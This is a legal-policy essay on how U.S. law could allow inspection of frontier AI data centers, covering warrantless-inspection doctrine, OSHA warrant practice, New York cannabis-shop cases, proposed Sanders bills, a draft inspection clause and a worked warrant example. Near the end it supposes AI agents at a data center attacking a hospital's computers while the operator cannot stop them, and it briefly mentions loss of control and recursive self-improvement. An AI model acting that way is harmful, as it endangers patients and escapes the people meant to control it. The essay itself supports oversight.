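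## What would a law allowing warrantless inspection of AI data centers have to contain?

Even if a court accepted frontier AI training as a closely regulated industry, the inspection law would still have to meet the three Burger criteria: a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without a warrant, and limits on inspectors that adequately substitute for a warrant. Congress could probably satisfy the first with good findings and the third with careful drafting. The need for warrantless entry would be much harder to show. Inspectors can get a warrant without telling the company, and the evidence a company could hide fastest might disappear before they got past the front desk, with or without a warrant.

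### Does the interest match the inspection?

Preventing a mass-casualty attack or a loss of control over an AI system is a substantial interest. In *Burger*, reducing car theft was enough. But Kansas failed this criterion in the kennel case because Judge Vratil saw little evidence that boarding kennels contributed to the problems the state wanted to solve. An AI law would therefore need to connect the danger to the sites inspectors visit and the things they check there. Counting chips and comparing training records with a developer's reports have a clear connection to catastrophic risk. Measuring cooling-fan noise has no such connection, and although a government may have good reasons to control noise, those reasons apply to any large industrial building and would not justify special treatment for AI.

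### What would surprise achieve?

Arguments for inspecting without a warrant have mostly relied on the need for surprise, so it matters how quickly a company could hide each thing inspectors want to see.

A company could stop a training job, delete logs or change who can access the model weights within minutes, but it could not hide a building, a substation or a row of generators. Moving thousands of chips would probably take days, since workers would have to disconnect them, truck them away and find somewhere to put them. A few dozen chips could leave in a van, which matters to officials tracing smuggled hardware but hardly affects whether a site can support a frontier training run. These are rough inferences from how the equipment works, and a court would want engineers to testify about them.

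Inspectors gain almost nothing from surprise when they are checking buildings, power supply or large numbers of chips. If they are refused entry, they can return with a warrant the next day and find the same racks. Such features resemble the building defects in *See*, where the Supreme Court required a warrant.

Jobs and logs look more like the guns in *Biswell* or the stolen car parts in *Burger*, which owners could move quickly. But the comparison is weakened because inspectors with a warrant can also arrive unannounced, and because surprise helps less at a data center than at a gun shop. Guns are hard to remove once an inspector is standing next to them, but an engineer in another state can wipe a data center's machines remotely, possibly before the inspector gets past security.

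The same fact undermines the Court's suggestion in *Patel* that police could guard a register until a hearing, because guarding a server does not stop someone from deleting its contents over the network. A duty to keep logs, and not to alter them once inspectors arrive, would protect the evidence better than either a guard or a right to enter without a warrant. It is also easier to defend, because the Court left intact the part of the Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to keep registers.

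The government's better argument is that inspections must be frequent to deter violations, as the Court thought in *Biswell*, and that an agency might make too few if it needed a warrant for each visit. The burden of getting warrants depends on the number of sites. If a law covered 50 sites and inspectors visited each one four times a year, they would need 200 warrants a year. The police unit in *Burger* made five to ten inspections a day, so it would have made 200 in 20 to 40 working days. An agency with so few sites to visit would find it hard to argue that getting warrants made its job impossible.

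Whether a court accepted warrantless entry as necessary would depend largely on whether it deferred to Congress, as in *Dewey*, or wanted evidence from practice, as the Sixth and Tenth Circuits did. The chance of acceptance might be about even if Congress held hearings and made specific findings about concealment, and perhaps one in four without that record. The most persuasive evidence would come from trying warrants first and recording how often companies refused, how long judges took and what had disappeared by the time inspectors got in.

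### What must the law fix in advance?

To replace a warrant, a law has to give the owner notice of who may inspect, when, where, how often and for what. The penalty for refusing an inspection matters too, because it determines whether the owner can object before the search. The mine safety act, New York's junkyard law and the Los Angeles hotel ordinance compare as follows.

| | Mine safety act (upheld) | Junkyard law (upheld) | Hotel ordinance (struck down) |
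|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Federal mine inspectors | Any police officer or motor vehicle official | Any city police officer |
| When | No advance notice | Business hours | "Whenever possible," when it least disrupts business |
| Where | Any mine | Vehicle dismantlers' premises | Front desk or nearby office |
| How often | At least four times a year underground, twice at the surface | No set number | No set number |
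| For what | Compliance with published safety standards | Required records, and the vehicles and parts they cover | Guest records |
| If the owner refuses | Agency asks a court for an injunction | Crime | Crime |

The hotel ordinance did not limit which hotels officers could choose or how often they could return, but the junkyard law had the same gaps, and the Court upheld it. The two decisions are hard to reconcile on these points alone, so a careful drafter would follow the mine act, which sets an inspection schedule and sends disputes over entry to a judge.

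Some details would need adapting for data centers. Limiting inspections to business hours matters less at a building that runs day and night, but it would hardly hinder inspectors, because a frontier training run typically lasts for weeks and will still be under way the next business day. The law would have to define where inspectors may go more carefully than it would for a mine, since a shared data center may contain the locked cages of tenants who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The law should also put every site on the same inspection schedule to keep officials from singling out one of the few companies covered.

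### What happened with New York's cannabis shops

The outcome of a recent New York case depended on where courts look for these limits. The state legalized recreational cannabis in 2021 and made its Office of Cannabis Management responsible for inspecting sellers. In 2024 the office's inspectors, along with armed officers from other agencies, searched several shops licensed to sell hemp, which is cannabis with very little of the intoxicant THC. At one Manhattan shop, 15 to 20 armed officers confronted a single clerk. The inspectors told the clerk to open a safe, searched the basement and locked cabinets, and seized stock kept for out-of-state online customers.

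In *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd* (2025), Marcelle, a trial judge in Albany, temporarily barred warrantless searches of the shops that had sued. Marcelle readily called hemp and marijuana sales closely regulated and presumed that the state met the first two *Burger* criteria. The state lost on the third because Marcelle found nothing in the statute that limited the timing or scope of the agency's searches or the inspectors' discretion, and the agency cited no regulation that did. By contrast, another part of the same statute required cities to adopt procedures to make their own cannabis inspections regular and predictable.

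Marcelle also found that officers carried out the searches unreasonably. Someone had switched off the shops' surveillance cameras, and inspectors had seized products without scanning the codes that linked to the products' laboratory certificates. The order still allowed reasonable inspections of the retail space by up to two inspectors, who had to be unarmed unless the agency had documented a specific security concern.

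On June 11, 2026, five judges of an appeals court, the Appellate Division's Third Department, unanimously reversed that order. In the court's opinion, Corcoran (2026), in *Matter of Super Smoke N Save LLC*, read the statute together with the agency's regulations and found that the two adequately defined the inspections. Under these rules:

- Applicants for a license must consent in advance to regulatory inspections.
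- Inspectors may visit defined places, including business vehicles, and examine specified products and records.
- The rules indicate which people inspectors may interview and warn that police may accompany them.
- Inspectors may not break into locked areas or cabinets. The agency can penalize a shop that does not cooperate, but only by issuing a citation that leads to a hearing.

The 2026 decision replaces the 2025 order, so commentary written between the two is out of date. For instance, Woislaw (2025) hoped in *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* that the trial ruling would be a turning point for regulated businesses generally.

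Apart from the regulations, the result differed because the appeals court treated the main claim as a facial challenge, an attack on the law itself and not on a particular search. The shops therefore had to show that the law could never operate constitutionally. Marcelle's order had permitted limited inspections under the same law, and Corcoran took this as a sign that the law could operate constitutionally. The court held that the shops should first have taken their complaints about individual searches through the agency's own hearings, and it did not approve what officers had done at the Manhattan shop.

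The decision therefore offers an AI regulator less support than its result suggests. The shops did not seriously dispute that warrantless inspections were necessary, the point an AI company would contest hardest. Corcoran mentioned a limit to business hours only for inspections under local laws, and identified no rule on how often state inspectors could return or how they picked shops. Woislaw lists timing and frequency among the typical limits in inspection laws. The shops also made no claim under New York's more protective constitution.

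The case may not be over either. The shops' lawyer said they would take it to New York's highest court, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches* (2026). The state bar association called the Fourth Amendment question "novel" in its digest of the ruling (NYSBA, 2026).

AI companies could also bring a facial challenge, perhaps before anyone had inspected them. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court made such challenges somewhat easier by considering only the searches that a law authorizes, so a government can't defend its law by pointing out that some owners consent or that officers sometimes have a warrant. But if the law contained clear limits, the companies would probably have to wait for an inspection and object to how officials conducted it.

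### The data center moratorium bill

A bill already before Congress mentions inspecting AI data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the Senate on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored a 2026 House bill of the same name. The Senate bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first.

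Under the Senate bill, a site counts as an AI data center if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts if it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling for its hardware. This second test would cover a large scientific computing center that trained no AI models. The bill also applies to buildings with several occupants.

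The Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each site and could verify information by issuing subpoenas, sending written questions, "conducting inspections" and making future permits depend on compliance. The bill has no further rules on inspections. It does not specify who would carry them out, at what hours or how often, or what would happen if a company refused.

The bill slightly limits the subject of inspections, since the information must relate to the moratorium or to the reports. The reports would cover 11 subjects, including water and energy use, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and subsidies. Training runs and model weights are not among them. Inspectors might have a reason to count server racks, because the bill defines a data center to include its racks, so adding some could count as upgrading the site.

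The clause would almost certainly fail the Burger criteria for warrantless entry. The bill's findings quote warnings about human extinction and mass unemployment, but the inspectors would mostly be checking meters and payrolls. A company can't quickly conceal a construction project, and officials could photograph it from the air. The Secretary could get wage and financial records by subpoena under the same subsection. Regulations might supply the missing limits, as they did in New York, but they would not show why inspectors needed to enter without a warrant.

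A court would probably not strike the clause down, because it doesn't mention warrantless inspections. The natural reading is that the Secretary may inspect with the company's consent or with a warrant.

### The superintelligence bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), in September 2026. It would pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that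 they would also need federal approval to deploy one.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the department the job of monitoring frontier systems throughout their existence and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligent system. Officials could hardly do all this without access to the machines or the models, but the summary mentions no inspections or right of entry. The full text may still include them. A power to monitor or supervise would not by itself authorize officials to enter a building without a warrant.

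The charter requirement would strengthen the case that the industry is closely regulated, and it would give each company notice to expect supervision. The bill's definition of what it bans would make the third criterion harder to meet. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. An inspector assigned to look for such traits would have a reason to examine almost any file or conversation in the company. To limit the search, the department would first have to turn the traits into specific tests and records.

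Casar has also proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Evidence of this would mostly be in code, job logs and staff members' memories. A company could hide or alter much of it quickly, so the argument for surprise inspections would be fairly strong. But a right to enter the data center would do little to preserve the evidence.

### A clause that might survive

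A warrantless inspection clause for AI data centers could, in plain words, provide the following:

1. **Place.** Inspectors may enter only the rooms where a company trains a model above the statutory computing threshold or stores its weights, and the power and network rooms that serve them. They may not open other tenants' cages.
2. **Inspectors.** Only trained civilian employees of the agency may inspect, in teams of no more than four. They must show identification and a written statement of what they may examine.
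3. **Time.** They may arrive without notice between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays.
4. **Frequency.** Each month the agency draws lots that give every covered site a one-in-four chance of a visit. It also visits any site that has gone a year without one. It may make extra visits only to check that a company has corrected a recorded violation or to follow up a reported safety incident.
5. **Subject.** Inspectors may count chips and record serial numbers, trace network connections, check the physical security that regulations require, and compare required job logs with the company's reports. They may not copy weights, read customers' data or search personal belongings.
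6. **Preservation.** Once inspectors show their identification, the company may not delete or alter the required logs. Ordinary work may continue.
7. **Refusal.** Inspectors may not force their way in. If the company refuses, the agency asks a federal judge for an order, and the judge hears both sides within two days. The company faces no penalty for refusing unless it disobeys the order. It can face one for destroying logs at any time.

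The rule on refusal is the most debatable choice. It follows the mine act, and because inspectors would need a judge's approval to enter over an objection, a court might uphold the clause even if it decided that frontier AI was not closely regulated. But the rule gives a reluctant company up to two days' warning, and an inspector who arrived with a warrant would get in sooner. Congress could make refusal an immediate offense, as New York did for junkyards, and accept a higher risk of losing in court. If it won't accept that risk, it may do better to require warrants from the start.

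The lottery is also open to challenge because a company can never be sure that another visit isn't coming, even though the average is about three a year. A fixed schedule would be easier to defend as certain and regular, but companies could prepare for inspections more easily. Under the mine act, inspectors visited the gassiest mines at irregular intervals, which offers some precedent for unpredictable timing.

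People will also disagree about whether the clause should cover logs. Inspectors need them to find out what a company has used its chips for, but including them would extend the search to the company's most sensitive records, some of which belong to customers if a cloud provider runs the site. Congress could leave logs out of the clause and have the agency demand them by subpoena.

Congress would also have to decide how much of this to put in the statute. The Third Department accepted limits that an agency had written in its regulations, and regulations are easier to update as hardware changes. But an agency that can write its own limits can usually loosen them, so the rules on place, frequency and refusal belong in the statute. The agency could reasonably update the list of hardware checks itself.

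## What would an inspection warrant for an AI data center require?

To get a warrant to inspect an AI data center, an agency needs a law that lets it inspect, a judge with power to issue the warrant, and probable cause in the relaxed sense that *Camara* introduced. It doesn't need a court to decide that frontier AI is closely regulated. A federal AI regulator could meet these three requirements fairly easily if Congress wrote the law with warrants in mind. Describing what inspectors may do with a company's data would be harder, because most of the decided cases concern physical hazards at workplaces.

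### Two ways to show probable cause

In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court gave agencies two ways to get an inspection warrant. An agency can offer specific evidence of an existing violation, or it can show that the site meets reasonable legislative or administrative standards for an inspection, for instance because the agency chose it under a neutral written plan based on general criteria. The Court's examples of such criteria were how employees in different industries are spread across an area and how often the agency wants to inspect each part of it.

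The evidence for a warrant does not have to be strong. In *In re Establishment Inspection of Anthony Marano Company*, the federal appeals judge Ripple (2022) describes a case that began in July 2021, when an employee of a Chicago produce wholesaler telephoned OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The employee said that a reversing forklift had hit a coworker on a loading dock in March. An inspector included this account in a warrant application and added that, in her experience, such an accident might involve violations of the forklift rules. The magistrate judge issued the warrant and later wrote that the complaint more than met the *Barlow's* standard.

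By that measure, an engineer's signed statement that a company ran an undeclared training job in a particular building would probably be enough. A report that the building was using a lot of electricity probably would not be, since any busy data center uses a lot.

Evidence of one violation usually supports only an inspection for that violation. In February 2016 an employee of Mar-Jac Poultry suffered burns, and OSHA obtained a warrant to expand its accident inspection to more of the company's facilities. In *Order Approving RR and Granting Motion to Quash* (2016), a federal court in Georgia canceled the warrant because the agency lacked probable cause for the expansion. According to J. J. Keller's *Can we refuse entry*, OSHA's manual now requires staff to tie injuries to a specific hazard, because injury logs alone will not ordinarily justify a broader inspection. An AI regulator would likewise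 have trouble using a safety incident involving one model to justify inspecting every hall on a campus.

### How OSHA got warrants without warning employers

After *Barlow's*, OSHA took more than two years to secure the power nationwide to get warrants *ex parte*, without the employer present, as the Court had suggested. OSHA's *Obtaining Warrants on an Ex Parte Basis and Prior to Attempting Entry* (1980) recounts the dispute. Six months after *Barlow's*, a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that the agency's existing regulation did not allow such warrants. OSHA amended the regulation the next month without asking for public comment, and the court rejected the amendment for that reason. An appeals court agreed in April 1980, although most other courts had sided with OSHA. The agency then invited comments, received 130, and issued a new rule that took effect in November.

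The dispute was about procedure, since even the Pennsylvania court accepted that the Fourth Amendment allows ex parte inspection warrants. Congress could spare an AI regulator the same delay by authorizing such warrants in the statute.

OSHA defended its rule with evidence about what happens when employers get notice. Some commenters described employers who shut down equipment when an inspector arrived and restarted it afterward. One commenter submitted a company memo that announced an inspection for the following week and told staff they had "the advantage of time." OSHA's lawyers in Dallas reported that hearings with the employer present delayed inspections by 10 to 60 days, and in one Philadelphia case the warrant came five months after the hearing. These lawyers had an interest in avoiding hearings, but they listed specific delays.

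The 1980 rule also lets OSHA get a warrant before an inspector first visits. It gives three examples of when this may be appropriate: the employer has refused before, the site is far from the agency's office, or the inspection needs special equipment or experts. A data center inspection would nearly always need special equipment or experts. Under the current regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Objection to inspection*, ex parte warrants are the preferred way to compel entry.

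### Inspection plans that courts accept

OSHA's present plan for choosing workplaces shows how much detail an agency can commit to in advance. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) applies to workplaces outside construction that have at least 20 employees. It draws on the injury figures that employers must submit, and it creates four lists:

- workplaces with high injury rates
- workplaces whose rates are well above average and rising
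- a random sample of workplaces that reported low rates, to check whether the figures are reliable
- a random sample of workplaces that failed to report

Software then picks between 5 and 50 workplaces at random for each local office. The office may visit them in any order, but it must normally open an inspection at every one before starting a new batch. It must document each name it removes. The previous version of the plan led to 652 inspections in about 20 months.

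The last two lists would be especially useful for AI. If inspectors visited only sites that reported a lot of computing, a developer could avoid inspection by underreporting or not reporting at all.

Judges have accepted plans of this kind. In 2024 the cannabis company Curaleaf kept OSHA out of a New Jersey facility that the agency had selected for its high rate of reported injuries. Bloomberg Law's *Cannabis Facility Loses Bid to Block Biden-Era OSHA Inspection* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge refused to cancel OSHA's warrant because the agency had followed a neutral plan.

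The boundary between the two routes is less settled. The Chicago wholesaler's accident also fell under a local OSHA program that schedules inspections after serious forklift complaints. The company argued that a program triggered by a complaint is not neutral, but the magistrate judge relied on the complaint itself, so this argument did not affect the outcome. An AI regulator should expect the same argument if its plan sends inspectors wherever someone reports a concern.

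A plan for AI data centers would also cover far fewer places than OSHA's, so criteria that look general may apply to only one owner. If only one company had sites above 900 megawatts, a rule that selected sites of that size for inspection would not be neutral in practice. The agency could reduce this risk by setting thresholds that cover several owners, and by doing so before it knows who will be on the list.

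### Where the judge's power comes from

Before *Barlow's*, Congress had already given OSHA a right to inspect, and the warrant was a lawful way to use it. A judge reviewing an AI regulator's warrant application will look for a similar grant of authority. The three state laws on frontier AI appear to contain none, so they would be a poor basis for a warrant.

Some federal statutes also specify how courts should help agencies carry out inspections. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets federal district courts order a company to comply with an attempted inspection. When a statute doesn't address the courts' role, the agency has to argue that the power to issue warrants is implied. That argument failed in *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application* (2025), in which Judge Andrew Edison of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to issue an inspection warrant for an immigration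 raid.

The government relied on *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo*, a 1981 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed such a warrant. That court had inferred the power to issue it from the immigration laws. Edison gave three reasons for not following it:

1. The search was inherently criminal. In 1981 employers faced no penalty for hiring people without work authorization, but Congress added civil and criminal penalties in 1986.
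2. The government wanted to find people, and a rule of criminal procedure, Rule 41, already governs warrants to search for and seize a person. Edison wrote that the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets federal courts issue orders no other law provides for, can't be used to get around such a rule.
3. The government had asked for a general warrant. It had identified particular employees it suspected of using other people's documents, but it wanted to search anywhere on the premises, including locked rooms, for anyone who might be in the country unlawfully.

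Edison thought the government might have had enough evidence for an ordinary search warrant covering several of the workers. Inside Privacy reports that he refused a second, similar application on June 9, 2025.

The ruling does not bind other judges, and at least two federal appeals courts have approved inspection warrants for immigration raids. The first reason would also be too broad if a court applied it to every law with criminal penalties, because the Supreme Court approved inspection warrants in *Camara* for a housing code that San Francisco enforced through the criminal courts. Even so, an AI law with prison terms would invite the same objection. The second reason has little to do with chips or logs, but the third applies directly, because a request to inspect "all systems" in a data center for signs of dangerous AI would have much the same fault as a request to open every locked room.

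It is also unclear which judges can issue inspection warrants and which can review those decisions. In the Chicago case, the magistrate judge said he had issued an order under his own authority, but the district judge treated it as a recommendation that she could review. According to Garmisa (2023), the magistrate judge, Gabriel Fuentes, returned to the "lingering confusion" about his authority after the appeal. Edison took the view that district judges cannot review a magistrate judge's ruling of this kind, although the government may apply again. An AI inspection statute could settle this by naming the judges who may issue warrants and the court that hears objections.

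### A worked example

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, Congress has passed such a law, and companies have declared 120 AI data centers to the agency. A regulation divides the data centers into two groups by electrical capacity.

| Group | Sites | Yearly chance of selection | Expected inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 500 megawatts | 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 |
| 500 megawatts or less | 100 | 1 in 5 | 20 |
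| All sites | 120 | | 30 |

The larger sites get more attention because they can support larger training runs. OSHA did something similar in its 1995 scheduling system, which put workplaces in random order but gave those in the 100 highest-ranked industries two chances to come near the top.

The agency would do better to draw exactly 10 sites at random from the first group and 20 from the second than to make a separate random choice for each site. Each site's chance of inspection is the same either way, but with separate choices the yearly total would vary, usually between about 21 and 39. A fixed total lets the agency know how many inspectors to hire.

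The arithmetic also helps a judge assess a claim of unfair treatment. If one company owns four of the 20 largest sites, the chance that a random draw selects all four in a given year is about 4 percent. One such year would be weak evidence of unfair treatment, but three in a row would be very hard to explain by chance.

Under random selection, a large site has a one in eight chance of going three years without a visit, and a smaller site has about an even chance. The agency could add a rule that it visits any site it has not inspected for five years. It also can't use the plan to select a site that nobody has declared. To enter a suspected secret data center, the agency would need specific evidence, or a second plan based on another list, such as the largest electricity customers in each state.

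Even if AI companies refused every inspection, the agency would file only 30 warrant applications a year, which would not burden the courts. In 1980, about 2.5 percent of employers refused OSHA inspections, for a total of almost 1,400 refusals. At that rate, the AI agency would face fewer than one refusal a year, though AI companies would probably refuse more often because they have more secrets than most employers.

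If the draw picks a 650-megawatt campus where one developer rents four halls and other tenants rent a fifth hall, the warrant application might read as follows:

| Subject | What the application would say |
|---|---|
| Selection | The regulation placed the site in the first group, and the January draw selected it. The agency attaches the plan, the record of the draw and a list of any sites it removed, with reasons. |
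| Place | Halls 1 to 4 and the power and network rooms that serve them. Inspectors may cross shared corridors but may not enter Hall 5 or private offices. |
| Hours | Inspectors arrive between 8 a.m. and noon on a weekday and leave by 6 p.m. |
| Staff | Six named inspectors, including two network engineers. The application identifies any outside expert and that person's employer. |
| Equipment | Barcode scanners, cameras for serial numbers, and clamp-on power meters. Inspectors connect nothing to the company's network. |
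| Copying | Serial numbers, and the start time, end time and chip count of each job in the past 90 days. No weights, training data, code or customer content. |
| Time limits | The inspection begins within seven working days and ends within ten. The agency gives the judge a list of everything it copied within five days after that. |

The limits of seven and ten working days come from two warrants that a magistrate judge in Delaware issued in August 2024, after UPS reported that workers had been hospitalized with heat exhaustion (Connolly, 2026, *United Parcel Service, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*).

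The agency should file the application under seal, because anyone who read it would learn which site is next. The agency could also deposit the full results of the January draw with the court, so that a company can later check that officials did not change the list.

Inspectors could not examine every chip in a large data center, so the warrant should let them take a random sample. If 1 percent of the racks differed from the company's declaration, a sample of 300 racks would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The inspectors would choose the racks at random after they arrived, so the company could not prepare a few for display and the inspectors would have no discretion to look for something else.

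### Describing data precisely

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe particularly what will be inspected, which is easier to do for racks than for data. In a footnote in *Barlow's*, the Court warned that documents require special care. The order in that case had let inspectors examine everything in the building that bore on safety, "including but not limited to records, files, papers." The Court rejected the Labor Department's position that an inspector could review documents on such a scale without a warrant. The 2024 warrants for UPS used nearly the same sentence as the *Barlow's* order but omitted the words about records, files and papers.

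An AI regulator's warrant needs to cover records, since the regulator can't determine what a company has trained from chip counts alone, but it can describe those records narrowly. If the warrant lists "the scheduler's record of each job that used more than 1,000 chips," an engineer knows which file to open and which fields to read. A warrant for "all records relating to AI safety" would let an inspector read almost anything, including employees' messages and legal advice.

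Inspectors may not know where the company keeps these records, and courts seem willing to allow for that. In the Chicago case, the warrant did not identify the loading dock because OSHA did not know which one it was. Fuentes accepted a description of the kind of area and hazard, although he called the warrant "not a model of clarity." An inspector at an AI data center could similarly ask for "the system that assigns jobs to chips in Halls 1 to 4" without knowing the product's name.

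Records stored outside the inspected building pose a harder problem. A terminal in Virginia, for example, can display logs from servers in Oregon. UPS raised a comparable point when OSHA, which had a warrant for the UPS worksite in Harrington, Delaware, wanted to put heat monitors in delivery trucks. UPS's lawyer questioned whether a warrant to enter the worksite allowed measurements on public roads. The warrant application had mentioned only devices worn by employees. OSHA let that warrant expire, and for a Texas worksite it obtained one that expressly covered trucks "originating from" the site. UPS objected again, and OSHA never installed a monitor under any of these warrants. Connolly's opinion on UPS's request for a permanent ban describes the dispute.

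An AI regulator that wants to use a terminal on the site to read records held elsewhere should therefore say so in its warrant application and explain why the statute allows it. If the statute is unclear, a subpoena to the company is safer.

### Mixed data, copied drives and live machines

A single drive at a cloud provider's site may hold pieces of many customers' files, and those customers may have their own rights in the data. A warrant based on the site's selection for inspection does not justify reading a hospital's files just because they share a drive with a developer's logs.

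Copying whole drives, which investigators call imaging, would make this worse. Imaging is common in criminal cases because it preserves deleted files and lets examiners work elsewhere. At a large data center, the copy might contain data from thousands of customers, and encryption could make it unreadable without keys that the provider doesn't have. Edison compared the immigration application to a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data on every phone in an area during a set period. The federal appeals court that covers Texas had held such warrants unconstitutional in 2024. A cloud provider could make the same comparison if officials copied everything to find one customer's training run.

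A better method is to have the company's staff run a search that the warrant spells out while an inspector watches. The inspector takes away only the results. Both sides can keep a cryptographic hash of the file searched, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A dishonest company could still show the inspector a doctored log, because it controls the machine. Inspectors could compare the log with power readings and network traffic, and a mismatch would give them specific evidence of a violation to support an application for a wider warrant.

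Tests on working machines need separate permission. OSHA's regulations require inspectors to avoid unreasonable disruption. If chips rent for an assumed $2 an hour each, a mistake that stops 100,000 of them for an hour wastes $200,000, plus any work lost from the interrupted training run. The warrant could limit inspectors to reading existing measurements at first, then let them test a small number of machines that the company takes out of service.

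Some tests would require preparation, such as finding a pause between jobs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) generally forbids advance notice of OSHA inspections but makes an exception where special preparations are necessary. Inspectors from an AI agency could likewise arrive unannounced to count chips and secure the logs, then return on an agreed date for the tests that need preparation.

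Model weights should stay at the data center. OSHA inspectors may take samples and photographs, but removing a copy of the weights carries a greater risk than removing an air sample, which has no value to a competitor, because a stolen copy may be worth nearly as much as the original. Few purposes require removing the weights. To check that a stored model is the one the developer reported, an inspector can have the company compute a hash of the weights and compare it with one it filed earlier. To test what the model can do, the agency's experts can run it on the company's own hardware. Illinois already follows a similar principle for its private audits.

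Congress could make an exception and let officials remove a copy of a model if they have evidence that the company is about to destroy the model, or that the company's machines would give false results. Even then, a judge should approve the removal separately and specify who will hold the copy, how they will secure it and when they will erase it. A general power to seize "equipment and materials" would be a weak basis for taking something so valuable.

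### When a company refuses to honor the warrant

OSHA found in 1980 that most employers let inspectors in once the inspectors had a warrant. The Chicago case shows how long an employer can delay an inspection by continuing to refuse. The company turned the inspector away on July 9, 2021. OSHA applied for a warrant on July 28 and received it the same day. On August 2 the inspector returned with the warrant and a deputy U.S. marshal, and the company refused again. It then asked the court to suspend the warrant and later moved to quash (cancel) it. OSHA asked the court to hold the company in contempt for disobeying the warrant.

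Fuentes ruled that the company had no right to court review of the warrant before the inspection. The district judge agreed on August 24 but suspended her order so that the company could appeal. In October 2022 the Seventh Circuit, in an opinion by Ripple, dismissed the appeal because the contempt request was still pending and the trial court had not finished with the case. Fifteen months after the first refusal, OSHA had still not inspected the loading dock.

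The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether a company has a right to review before an inspection. Fuentes's court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, repeated in *In re Establishment Inspection of Anthony Marano Co* that companies have no such right. Other courts have ruled on motions to quash, as the judges in the Mar-Jac and Curaleaf cases did.

A company that wants to be heard before an inspection can usually refuse entry and raise its objections when the agency seeks contempt, but it may face penalties if it loses. In *Pelton Casteel, Inc. v. Marshall* (Cummings, 1978), the appeals court reviewed a case in which the trial judge had refused to quash a warrant and held the company in civil contempt at the same time. Judges can be more lenient, as when the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire denied a contempt motion against the gun maker Sturm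 Ruger, which had blocked an OSHA inspection in July 1998. The court instead considered whether the company should have to explain why it would not comply.

Whether inspectors may force their way in is uncertain. The Seventh Circuit left the question open, though it had said earlier that contempt is the standard way to enforce these warrants. Even if it is allowed, forced entry would be a poor choice at a data center because officers would still need the operators' help to find the right logs and avoid damaging the machines.

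Making it a crime to refuse an inspection could slow the agency down by allowing the company to appeal right away. The Third Circuit let a pharmacy immediately appeal an order refusing to quash an inspection warrant because federal drug law made refusal a crime. The court saw no reason to make the pharmacy risk prosecution to be heard. OSHA's statute does not make refusal a crime, which is one reason the Chicago company could not rely on that decision.

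Delay would especially help an AI company in two ways. First, a data center may delete job logs automatically after a few weeks, so a judge who suspends a warrant should also order the company to preserve them. Second, legal deadlines can expire. OSHA had until September 26, 2021, six months after the forklift accident, to penalize violations connected with it. The agency asked the court to pause the deadline, and the company replied that the court had no power to do so. An AI statute should expressly pause such deadlines while a company refuses a valid warrant.

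After an inspection, a company can contest the warrant when the agency tries to penalize it. In a case before OSHRC, the federal commission that reviews OSHA's citations, Davis Metal argued that OSHA broke its own rules by getting a warrant without notice and gave the magistrate a false statement. The commission's judge declined to dismiss the case immediately but let the company present evidence for its claims. If such a challenge succeeds, the company may be able to have the evidence suppressed, so that the agency can't use it. In 1980, OSHA considered it unresolved whether suppression was available in these proceedings, but the government argued in the Chicago case that it was.

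Suppressing evidence would protect an AI company from a fine but not from the loss of its secrets, because officials would already have read them. Strict limits on copying would therefore help the company more than a right to object after the inspection.

### Emergencies and criminal investigations

Officials don't need a warrant to deal with an emergency. The leading case on what they may do afterward is *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), which involved a fire. According to Justia's summary, firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant or consent, and may seize evidence of the cause that is in plain view. If smoke and darkness stop the investigation, investigators may leave and return at daylight without a warrant. For later visits to find the cause, they need an inspection warrant. If they find probable cause to believe someone set the fire deliberately and want more evidence for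 a prosecution, they need a criminal search warrant.

If batteries in a data center catch fire at 3 a.m., firefighters can enter any hall the fire might reach, including the locked cages of tenants who have nothing to do with it. The same emergency probably covers an investigator who returns at 8 a.m., once the smoke has cleared, but it does not cover one who returns the following week to test the remaining batteries. Even a delay of several hours can be too long. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), the Court held that the emergency did not justify a search of a private home that began at 1:30 p.m., when the fire had been out since 7 a.m. A business might get slightly more leeway than a home, but an agency would be unwise to count on it.

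Suppose, in a less familiar kind of emergency, that AI agents running at the site are attacking a hospital's computers and the operator can't or won't stop them. Officials could very likely enter without a warrant to disconnect the machines, because people might die while they waited for one. Once the attack had stopped, officials would need consent, a subpoena or an inspection warrant to read three months of logs and find out why it happened. The attack itself would be strong evidence in support of a warrant.

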